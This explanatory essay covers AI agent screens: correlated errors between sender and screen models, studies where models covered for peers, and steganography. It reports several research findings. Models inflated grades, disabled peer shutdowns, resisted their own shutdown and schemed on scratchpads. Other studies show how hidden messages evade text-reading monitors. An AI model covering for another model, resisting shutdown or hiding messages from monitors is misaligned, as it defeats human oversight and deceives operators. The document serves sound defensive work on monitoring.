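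Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference, mainly because the panel included good judges, but did not eliminate it. Collecting several votes also takes more compute than collecting one, and the judges may all make the same mistake.

None of these experiments measured a screen between agents in a long job. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and models since replaced by newer ones, and they had few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action without being pushed into it. Their results are a good reason to avoid asking an agent to approve what it has just done, especially since a developer only has to start a new conversation for the review. But they don't show how many more harmful messages a screen would catch at a real handoff if it reviewed them in a new conversation. A developer would have to measure that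 with fresh messages from the agents it will screen.

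## Errors that different models share

Moving the review to a new conversation doesn't help if the screen makes the same mistake as the sender. Suppose the research subagent in the invoice example recommends a library that was the standard choice for years but is no longer maintained. The subagent learned from text that praised the library. If the screen learned from much the same text, it will find the recommendation sensible and let it through, regardless of which agent sent it.

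The usual advice is to choose a screening model from another model family, because it may make different mistakes. How much this helps depends on how strongly the two models' errors correlate.

### What a shared miss costs

Suppose two checkers read every message, and each misses a share *p* of the faulty ones. For each faulty message, a checker scores 1 if it misses the fault and 0 if it catches it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average product over all faulty messages is the share that get past both.

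If the misses are unrelated, that average is *p* × *p*. If the checkers tend to miss the same faults, the average is higher by an amount called the covariance. The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and each standard deviation here is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The covariance is therefore *r* · *p*(1 − *p*), which gives

share missed by both = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

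The table shows the result when each checker misses 20% of faults.

| Correlation *r* | Missed by both | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 16% |

If two checkers' misses correlate at *r* = 0.8, adding the second checker reduces misses only from 20% to 16.8%. It also adds false alarms if either checker can block a message. Two checkers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages would together flag about 2% if their false alarms were unrelated, and about 1.5% if their false alarms correlated at 0.5.

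The effect of *r* is easy to underestimate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes having many agents do the same step and vote, defines error correlation in the same way. It derives an upper limit on the group's error rate of (1 − *r*) times the rate for independent agents, plus *r* times a single agent's rate. For eleven agents that each err 5% of the time, the paper concludes that a correlation of about 0.99 would still meet its target of 3.4 errors per million. But its limit at *r* = 0.99 is almost 5%, hardly better than a single agent. Even *r* = 0.01 would allow about 500 errors per million.

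The formula describes two checkers, but a sender and a screen can fail together in a similar way. If the screen works out its own answer and compares it with the message, it misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer.

### How often two wrong models agree

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same errors. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and again found correlated errors.

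When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

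Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. Accuracy had a much larger effect than the developer on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the difference was about 5 points. A developer who switches to another company's screening model may therefore gain less independence than they lose by upgrading both models to more accurate ones.

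Unlike *r*, this measure does not account for how often the two models fail on the same question. Two models could have *r* = 0 and still give the same wrong answer whenever both failed. If a screen's only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", each message has just one wrong verdict, so two wrong screens would always agree.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges without an answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. A screen weaker than the sender could block good work for the same reason.

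### Measuring similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure called CAPA. It compares how often two models choose the same answer with how often they would do so if they were equally accurate but unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their answers are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions and both will give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 83%, they exceed that by 17.7 points out of a possible 34.7, so their similarity is about 0.51. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. CAPA also uses the probability a model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different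 options still count as fairly similar.

CAPA is closer to *r* than Kim and colleagues' measure is. It equals *r* exactly when there are only two possible answers, the models have equal error rates, and the calculation doesn't use probabilities. With more than two options, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas *r* counts them as a shared failure.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how strongly judges favor similar models. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and a model's similarity to a judge correlated with the score that judge gave it at 0.84 on average. This is partly because accurate models resemble good judges and also deserve high scores. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen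 model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. The study used open models from early 2025 or earlier, but studies of newer models also find strongly correlated errors.

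### Newer measurements

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured *r*, the correlation between judges' errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The difficulty of some pairs seems to explain only a small part of the correlation, which fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people disagreed about equally.

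A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

With *k* = 9 judges and a correlation of *r* = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

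The correlation can be even higher among the strongest models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). With *p* = 0.08, the formula for shared misses predicts that two of them will both be wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were unrelated. When the researchers included three Gemini models, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs of leading models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

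Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reported a still higher correlation of 0.77, but it isn't comparable. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Because every model's error includes the same outcome, the errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened and two forecasters each picked random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6, their errors would correlate at about 0.99, whereas two checkers that guessed at random would have an *r* of 0. All three models did share a bias, overestimating how often the answer would be yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

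*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares AI judges that rate work against written criteria. The judges included language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted ratings and writes no text. In 84 cases where Jev was confident but disagreed with human raters, the language models gave the same rating as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If their errors were unrelated, they would have matched Jev about 50% of the time, because some wrong ratings are common anyway. For a similar classifier from Perplexity, the language models matched its rating 86.5% of the time, compared with the 47.9% expected from unrelated errors.

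These percentages can't replace *r* in the formula because they cover only errors that the researchers selected for high confidence. In most of Jev's cases with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with each other, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable.

In a layered screen, a stronger second model might therefore repeat the first check's confident misses even if it saw them. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such a screen, in which each classifier passed its uncertain cases to a language model. The screen usually saved money, but with the vendors' cheaper language models it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

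### What another family buys

The best evidence for mixing families comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model solved a problem and another, the verifier, accepted or rejected the answer. They then calculated

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

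Suppose a model solves 60% of problems. If a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, about 82% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If a verifier more closely related to the model accepts the same share of correct answers but 60% of the wrong ones, the gain falls to 9 points. This measure of gain assumes that the model can keep trying until the verifier accepts an answer.

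Verification generally produced the largest gains when the verifier came from a different family, and the smallest when a model checked its own answers. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when those models came from other families. As models became more accurate, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families. Part of this could be judges' preference for models in their own family.

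Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it. The error about the abandoned library is one of factual recall, so a screening model from another family might not help much.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of replacing one model in a chain with a model from another family. Two roles quoted evidence for or against a claim, and an auditor judged each quotation without being told which side it was meant to support. A program then reached a verdict from the quotations that passed, or abstained if none did. The researchers replaced an auditor from the Qwen family with a Gemma model of similar size and kept everything else the same.

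Using a Gemma auditor instead of a Qwen auditor didn't make the errors more independent. Among claims that a Qwen model had judged wrongly by itself, the chain's verdicts were wrong in 32 of 59 cases (54%) with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 (46%) with the Qwen auditor, a difference that could be due to chance. As single judges, the larger Qwen model and Gemma were both wrong on 124 of 296 claims, compared with about 66 expected if their errors were unrelated. The larger Qwen model's errors had a correlation of about 0.78 with Gemma's, but only 0.52 with those of a smaller Qwen model.

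The two larger models both tended to answer that there wasn't enough information to judge a claim. For example, one claim named two men who had received prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the men and their sentences but didn't name them. The small Qwen model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, but the larger Qwen model and Gemma both answered that there wasn't enough information. The larger Qwen judge was 10 percentage points more accurate when combined with a chain that used the small Qwen model as auditor. But the small model was just as accurate judging the claims alone, and it took much less time.

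### The cost of a weaker screen

Models of very different ability tend to make different mistakes. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's tests, errors by leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. The small models were wrong about 34% of the time, however. When two checkers have different miss rates, the formula becomes

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

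If these error rates applied to faulty messages, about 3.6% of faults would get past both a leading model and a small one, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. The small model would be a slightly better backup than a second leading model, even though it makes four times as many errors. This gives some support to using weak trusted monitors, whether or not a stronger model can be trusted.

A checker that was also wrong about 34% of the time on harmless messages would wrongly block too many of them for any developer to accept. Letting the models vote doesn't solve this either. A majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than GPT, Claude and Grok together (93.3%).

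A screen from another family can also raise false alarms because it lacks information the sender has. In Song's experiment with planted errors, about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from such gaps. In most of these cases, the reviewer wrongly reported that a feature or tool connected with the model that wrote the work didn't exist. The benefit of outside review also depended on the kind of work. Every outside reviewer did better than Claude at reviewing Claude's technical tutorials, but Claude did better than all of them at reviewing its own code. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

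### Evidence from agents' work

Most of these measurements come from exam questions, short texts or ratings. None of the studies measures *r* for a sender and a screen on the messages that agents exchange in a real job, but a few come closer.

By Song's count, a fresh Claude review missed 94 of 150 errors planted in code and documents, a GPT-5.4 review of the same material missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54. These counts give a rough correlation of 0.31 between the two reviews' misses, lower than most of the figures for judges from different companies. The estimate comes from one pair of reviews, and an automatic program decided which errors each had found, so another test could easily give a different figure.

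*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that models checking agents' work each make their own kinds of errors. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 was more lenient, while Claude remained strict about facts and formatting. These differences are encouraging for screens that combine different models, but the finding is based on reading individual errors, and the paper did not measure how often two models missed the same fault. A strict model may catch faults that a lenient one misses just because it flags more of everything, and a developer could get the same effect by lowering the lenient model's alarm threshold.

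A screen that isn't a language model may make different errors from one that is. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares a language-model judge with a statistical monitor on live agent runs. The judge caught every case of goal drift but scored only 0.18 on corrupted context, where the monitor scored 1.00. The monitor did poorly on goal drift. It also needed new calibration for each system. A version calibrated on a Qwen agent did little better than guessing on a Llama agent (AUROC 0.53), but reached 0.89 after recalibration. A different design doesn't guarantee different errors, however. Jev isn't an ordinary language model either, yet language models repeated its confident errors.

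A developer can estimate *r* for their own application by planting known faults in real messages and counting how many each checker misses and how many both miss. This takes a fairly large sample. If each checker misses 20% of 100 planted faults, the expected number missed by both is 4 at *r* = 0 and 12 at *r* = 0.5, and chance can move either count by several.

The information a screen can look up may matter more than which company trained it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that when models checking an agent's payments wrongly approved the same fraud, they shared the evidence they had read rather than a model family. In the library example, a screen from the sender's family could catch the mistake by checking the date of the last release, while a screen from another family that read only the recommendation might still approve it.

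## Models that cover for other models

A screen can also engage in deliberate cover, which means it recognizes a fault but doesn't report it. In the invoice example, it might notice that the install command points to an unknown address and still approve the message. A more capable screen wouldn't help, because this one has already found the problem.

The best-known evidence comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They gave eight models office tasks in which honest work would lead to the shutdown of another AI model, the peer. All eight sometimes protected the peer, although nobody had told them to.

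### Grading a model that is about to fail

The tasks take place at a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. In one, the model under test marks 20 of the peer's answers, and the company retires the peer if its score falls below a threshold. In another, the model summarizes a year of financial data and gives a grade from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which triggers the peer's shutdown.

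In *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication posted on LessWrong, researchers varied the relationship between the two models through a record of past collaboration. The record gave the pair a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. The grading model found this record in a company file, in both the file and its own instructions, or in a stored memory. The peer's work deserved to fail in every case, so an honest grader would fail it whatever the relationship.

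A model might also inflate a grade by mistake, so the researchers subtracted a baseline rate. For example, if a model passed a failing peer in 30% of runs and the baseline was 10%, the inflation rate would be 20 percentage points. In another version of the experiment, they told the model in some runs that people were monitoring it, to see whether it graded honestly only when watched.

Five of the eight models came from American companies: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The other three, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, were open-weight Chinese models.

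### Inflated grades and open refusals

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that GPT 5.2 misrepresented results at a moderate rate whether the peer was good, neutral or bad. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rates. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. The model wrote that this would lift the peer above the threshold, on a scratchpad that the researchers had said nobody would monitor.

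Neither Dietrich nor Kahn gives percentages for inflated grades. The figures that drew attention measure other misbehavior, such as interfering with a peer's shutdown or saving a copy of the peer. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash disabled a good peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials.

Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly. It called the shutdown "unethical", argued that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to change the user's mind. Song told Kahn that she didn't know why Haiku objected openly when most of the others acted covertly. In a screen, a refusal is much less dangerous than a false pass because the operator knows there is no verdict. But Dietrich points out that a model that refuses instructions on its own ethical grounds is also harder to control.

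The replication covered five of the models. All five skewed their evaluations in the peer's favor, even when the peer was bad, and more so when it was good. The results for GPT 5.2 and Haiku were within 10 percentage points of the published values, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with their setup unchanged, their results also differed from the published ones. Google may have changed something behind the interface, in which case the published rates are already out of date. The replication therefore supports the direction of the effect but not its published size.

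### A goal, a role or a response to cues

Potter and colleagues describe peer-preservation as a goal that nobody assigned to the models. Critics thought this description made the models sound too human. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute preferred to say that "models are just doing weird things", according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai wasn't surprised by the results, since models learn from human writing and people tend to protect each other.

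Potter replied that the name describes an outcome, not "an intrinsic motive". The paper lists several possible causes, including role-play, patterns copied from training text, an overly broad idea of harm and a real drive to preserve other models. Song told Kahn that the team doesn't know which is right.

Another objection is that the scenario prompts the behavior. In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported that models' attempts to avoid their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Without that language, the risk fell almost to zero. *SchemeArena* (2026) similarly found that adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in four older models, although some scheming occurred without such a goal.

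Song answered that her team's prompts contained no such language. This rules out one cue, but the scenarios contain others. A model that reads a file about its excellent relationship with a peer, just before deciding whether the peer survives, may treat the file as a hint about what to do next. Models did protect peers more when the trust score was higher, but this would happen whether they were following a hint, playing the role of a loyal colleague or trying to save the peer.

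Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, tested four models and found that merely mentioning another model raised GPT-4o's rate of resisting its own shutdown from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. These figures measure self-preservation, not leniency toward a peer. Some of the models overrode the instructions, some refused on principle and some complied fully.

Models may also have recognized that the scenario was a test. This could raise or lower the measured rates of peer protection, because a model might play along with the scenario or behave better than usual. In the replication, smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to protect peers more, and one suggested reason is that they were less aware of being tested. If so, the rates measured for the large models might be too low.

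The most informative follow-up replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* found no significant difference between how much the four models in this test protected people and how much they protected AI peers. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The models may instead be applying the idea of harm too broadly, which would also match the reasons Haiku gave, but the result is equally consistent with imitation of human behavior.

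Press accounts disagree about what a later study by Thilo Hagendorff's team in Stuttgart found. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. But Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) reports that 38% of agents sabotaged their own shutdown. Neither account mentions inflated grades.

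### How close this comes to routine screening

The shutdown tests are a poor guide to how often an ordinary screen would cover for an agent. Such a screen blocks a message without shutting down the sender, and it rarely has a record of how its past interactions with the sender went. Claude Code's classifier, for example, would normally receive no information about shutdowns or past interactions.

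The tests by Potter and colleagues are closer to the situation of a manager agent that evaluates the same subagents for months, remembers them and knows that the operator replaces the weak ones. The researchers also ran a test in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often saved the peer. But that test involved moving files rather than grading, and the situation was still invented.

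*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is more like routine screening. Three models judged the safety of responses written by a model they had no relationship to. The researchers kept the responses the same but added one sentence telling the judges either that low scores would lead to that model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

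The table shows how often each judge flagged subtly harmful responses in one of the test sets.

| Judge | No consequence stated | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

All three judges became more lenient, perhaps because any mention of high stakes makes a judge less likely to condemn. This doesn't look much like an attempt to save a model. If it were, the threat of shutdown should have had the largest effect, and it didn't for any of them.

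The effect was also less consistent than it appears in the table. On a second test set, Qwen flagged 41.3% of subtly harmful responses when no consequence was stated and 41.3% to 43.3% when one was. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points toward leniency, but averaging their detailed results for the two safety test sets gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Some of the leniency was useful, since in the first set Qwen wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses when no consequence was stated but 7.3% when it read about retraining.

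Developers can easily address a screening model's tendency to cover for other models by withholding information about what its verdict will do to the sender. The model doesn't need this information to judge a message.

### Telling cover from bias and shared error

If a screen approves the bad install command because of an error it shares with the sender, it has failed to detect that the address is wrong. It would approve the same command from any sender, whatever the consequences, but should reject it when given the correct address.

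If bias caused the screen's error, the verdict changes when the developer changes the apparent author or the stated consequences but not the command. The screen's reasoning doesn't reveal the bias. Gupta and colleagues' results fit this description, as does a model's leniency toward an action that the conversation presents as the model's own.

Some models are lenient regardless of who wrote the work or what is at stake. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether agents have completed computer tasks. These judges made three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, and they relied far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. If removing the account corrects the verdict, the judge was probably just too trusting.

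Showing that a screening model deliberately covered for another model requires evidence that it detected the fault. For example, its reasoning might identify a wrong address in a command that its report calls safe. Or it might report a fault when nothing is at stake but omit the same fault when the sender faces shutdown. This second kind of evidence is weaker, because bias could also have kept the model from detecting the fault when the sender was at risk. Gemini 3 Pro's scratchpad is fairly good evidence of deliberate cover, since it linked the false marks to keeping the peer above the threshold.

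A monitor that approves sabotage may have missed it rather than covered for another model. In one test in *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026), monitors reviewed research advice that quietly undermined safety. Models with no training in cover-ups approved 71% to 79% of it because the cases were hard. The researchers therefore counted an approval as collusion only if the monitor had identified the sabotage in its reasoning.

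To show that a monitor is covering for another model, a developer needs to find that the monitor recognized that the behavior broke the rules. Even a correct description of the behavior may not be enough to show this. Kezendirane's Gemini monitor usually described the padded list of orders correctly without flagging it, but it had no apparent reason to protect the agent and may not have regarded the padding as cheating.

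Conversely, a monitor may recognize a fault without writing it down. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's judgments for any mention of the stated consequences and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But finding none is surprising, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear by chance in thousands of passages about harmful content, so the search may have missed some mentions.

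Reasoning was much more open in the replication. When Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification in 99% of transcripts. This analysis seems to cover only the tasks about moving files, so a model might be less candid when it inflates a grade.

### Relying on an untrusted monitor

Deliberate cover matters most when the monitor is untrusted, especially when it is a copy of the agent, since a copy may share any hidden aim the agent has. The two wouldn't need to signal each other secretly, because each could act on that aim independently. Rivera and colleagues note that automated audits already use models from the same family as both auditor and target.

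In October 2026, researchers reported that retraining a monitor on one kind of cover-up that had been caught also reduced kinds that hadn't been caught, from 91% of cases to between 14% and 20%, with three of the four methods they tried. They had trained the monitors to cover up beforehand, so the study doesn't show how often this behavior arises naturally. Part of the remaining rate may be ordinary error, since the original models missed a similar share of the same cases (18% and 25%).

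Retraining may also change the form of the behavior. The replication tested one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its ordinary training. Its combined rate of peer-protecting behavior hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points, but it saved the peer's files less often and more often behaved well only when watched. A developer who tested only whether the model saved the peer's files would have seen a large improvement.

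A weak, trusted monitor avoids some of this risk, but the Qwen results give some reason to doubt the usual assumption that a weak model is too limited to cover for another. The smallest model often did not read the record of its relationship with the peer until the researchers added a reminder. The smaller models may also have been following the scenario without any plan, which would still produce a false report.

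Dietrich proposes removing model names from what a supervising model reads, but hasn't tested this. Since models protected human employees about as much as AI peers, removing the history and the consequences would probably help more than removing names. Dietrich also suggests giving a model the same inputs with and without signs of monitoring, and treating a consistent difference in behavior as a failure. A developer could run that test on a screen with planted faults, but a model that suspects a test in both versions might pass.

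Until there is better evidence, an untrusted monitor's alarms are more useful than its approvals, because a person or program can check an alarm against the message, while an approval offers nothing specific to check. For high-stakes actions, an operator should require a second check that doesn't depend on the same model, such as a fixed rule, a test of the finished work or human review.

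## Messages hidden in ordinary text

Even a capable and honest screen can miss a message hidden inside something that looks ordinary, such as a status report. Hiding a message this way is called steganography. It differs from encryption, which conceals a message's content but not its existence.

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described the problem of hidden messages with a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. A warden reads every letter between their cells and delivers only those that look innocent, so the prisoners have to hide their plan in letters about something else. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that Simmons used the story to get academics interested in classified work on verifying arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities, and each side had to make sure that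 the other's sensors couldn't secretly send out forbidden information, such as where the missiles were.

In a multi-agent application, the agents correspond to the prisoners and the screen to the warden. A passive warden only reads the letters, and an active one may also change them.

### How much a screen can detect

Hiding messages usually changes an agent's writing slightly, because the agent uses some words more or less often than it otherwise would. In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed measuring security by the size of this change. Let C(*x*) be the probability that an agent writes the text *x* when it has nothing to hide, and S(*x*) the probability that it writes *x* when it is hiding messages. The relative entropy between the two is

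D = sum over all texts *x* of C(*x*) · ln(C(*x*) / S(*x*))

D is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they become more different. Under Cachin's definition, a way of hiding messages is ε-secure if D is at most ε. The formula uses natural logarithms, so D is measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

This definition limits every screen that reads only the text. The gap between a screen's detection rate and its false-positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance, the measure *d* in Hu and Wang's limit on monitors. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality shows that this distance is at most √(D/2). Therefore

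detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(ε/2)

If ε is 0.02, the square root is 0.1, so a screen that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages can catch at most 11% of messages with hidden content. Among 10,000 messages, 10 of them with hidden content, it would catch at most about one and raise about 100 false alarms.

Suppose an agent normally begins half its reports with "Done" and half with "Finished", but begins 60% with "Done" when it is hiding messages. Then ε is about 0.02. A screen that flagged every report beginning with "Done" would flag 60% of the reports with hidden messages and 50% of the ordinary ones, a difference of only 10 percentage points.

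The limit loosens when a screen can judge many messages together. If the messages are independent, the probability of a whole series is the product of the individual probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so *n* messages have *n* times the relative entropy of one:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(*n*ε/2)

With ε at 0.02 and false alarms at 1%, the ceiling rises to 33% for 10 messages and 51% for 25, and it no longer limits detection by 100. A real screen may do much worse than the ceiling. One that counted the openings of reports would catch the agent in the example only about 38% of the time with 100 reports, but about 98% of the time with 500.

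Building that screen would require knowing which words to count and how often the agent normally uses them. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this information is hard to get when the agent is a language model. To learn what innocent text looks like, a developer needs samples without hidden messages, but finding such samples requires a way to detect hidden messages.

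### What perfectly secure hiding requires

If ε is 0, collecting more messages doesn't help, because *n* times 0 is still 0. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved that hiding is perfectly secure, meaning ε is 0, if and only if it comes from a coupling. The sender first scrambles the message with a secret key so that it looks random. The coupling then pairs scrambled messages with texts without changing the overall probability of any text. In their tests with GPT-2, an early language model, the difference from ordinary text was no larger than the computer's rounding error.

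The proof assumes that the two parties already share a secret key and know the exact probability of every possible text. It also assumes that the warden is passive, so the text arrives unaltered. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concede that these conditions are often unrealistic, partly because normal writing changes over time and with context. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adds that the method makes some errors in transmission and needs too much computation to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary.

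An agent that writes in the usual way doesn't control its word probabilities precisely enough to use this method, although it might be able to run a program that does. A developer can make running such a program harder by limiting the agent's tools. But the theorem means that even an ideal text-reading screen can't prove that a message has no hidden content.

### From GPT-4 to current models

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, applied these ideas to language-model agents. They defined secret collusion as collusion through hidden channels that look like innocent communication, and explained why training might encourage it. Suppose two agents do better at their task by colluding, but lose more than they gain if someone catches them. Secret collusion then earns the highest score, followed by honest work and then open collusion. Training that rewards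 the score could therefore favor hidden messages even if nobody wanted them. In tests, GPT-4 was clearly better at steganography than earlier models, but its abilities were limited.

Later that year, according to Anwar and colleagues, *Hidden in Plain Text* by Mathew and colleagues showed that hidden communication could emerge when models were trained against an overseer.

More recent results depend heavily on the task. *NEST* (February 2026) reported that leading models couldn't yet reliably hide their reasoning in innocent-looking text. Hiding a short message is easier. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) an ordinary request, a secret and a rule for hiding the secret in the answer. Each model then tried to read the secrets back from its own answers, and a program separately checked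 whether the secrets were there.

Among 7,200 answers, the program found 168 secrets that the models had hidden but couldn't read back. A developer who tests only whether a secret gets through would conclude that the models had failed to hide them. In 706 answers, the program found the secret in a pattern that the rule hadn't specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these, which made up 28.1% of its answers, compared with 1.0% for Claude and 0.3% for GPT.

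The models also differed greatly in how well they recovered the secrets. From the same 158 answers, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 secrets, GPT 19 and Claude one. On a smaller set, Claude improved from 5 of 72 to 57 of 72 after the researchers explained how to find the hidden symbols, while GPT improved only from 16 to 30. A screening model from another family might therefore miss a hidden message that it could read if told how to find the symbols.

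Small changes to a text may not stop its reader from recovering a hidden message. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the secret hidden in each of 58 answers, Gemini still returned the original secret 44 times, perhaps because it corrected what looked like a spelling mistake.

### A code that nobody taught

The models in that experiment had instructions to hide something. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the agents worked out a code even though they had instructions not to hide anything.

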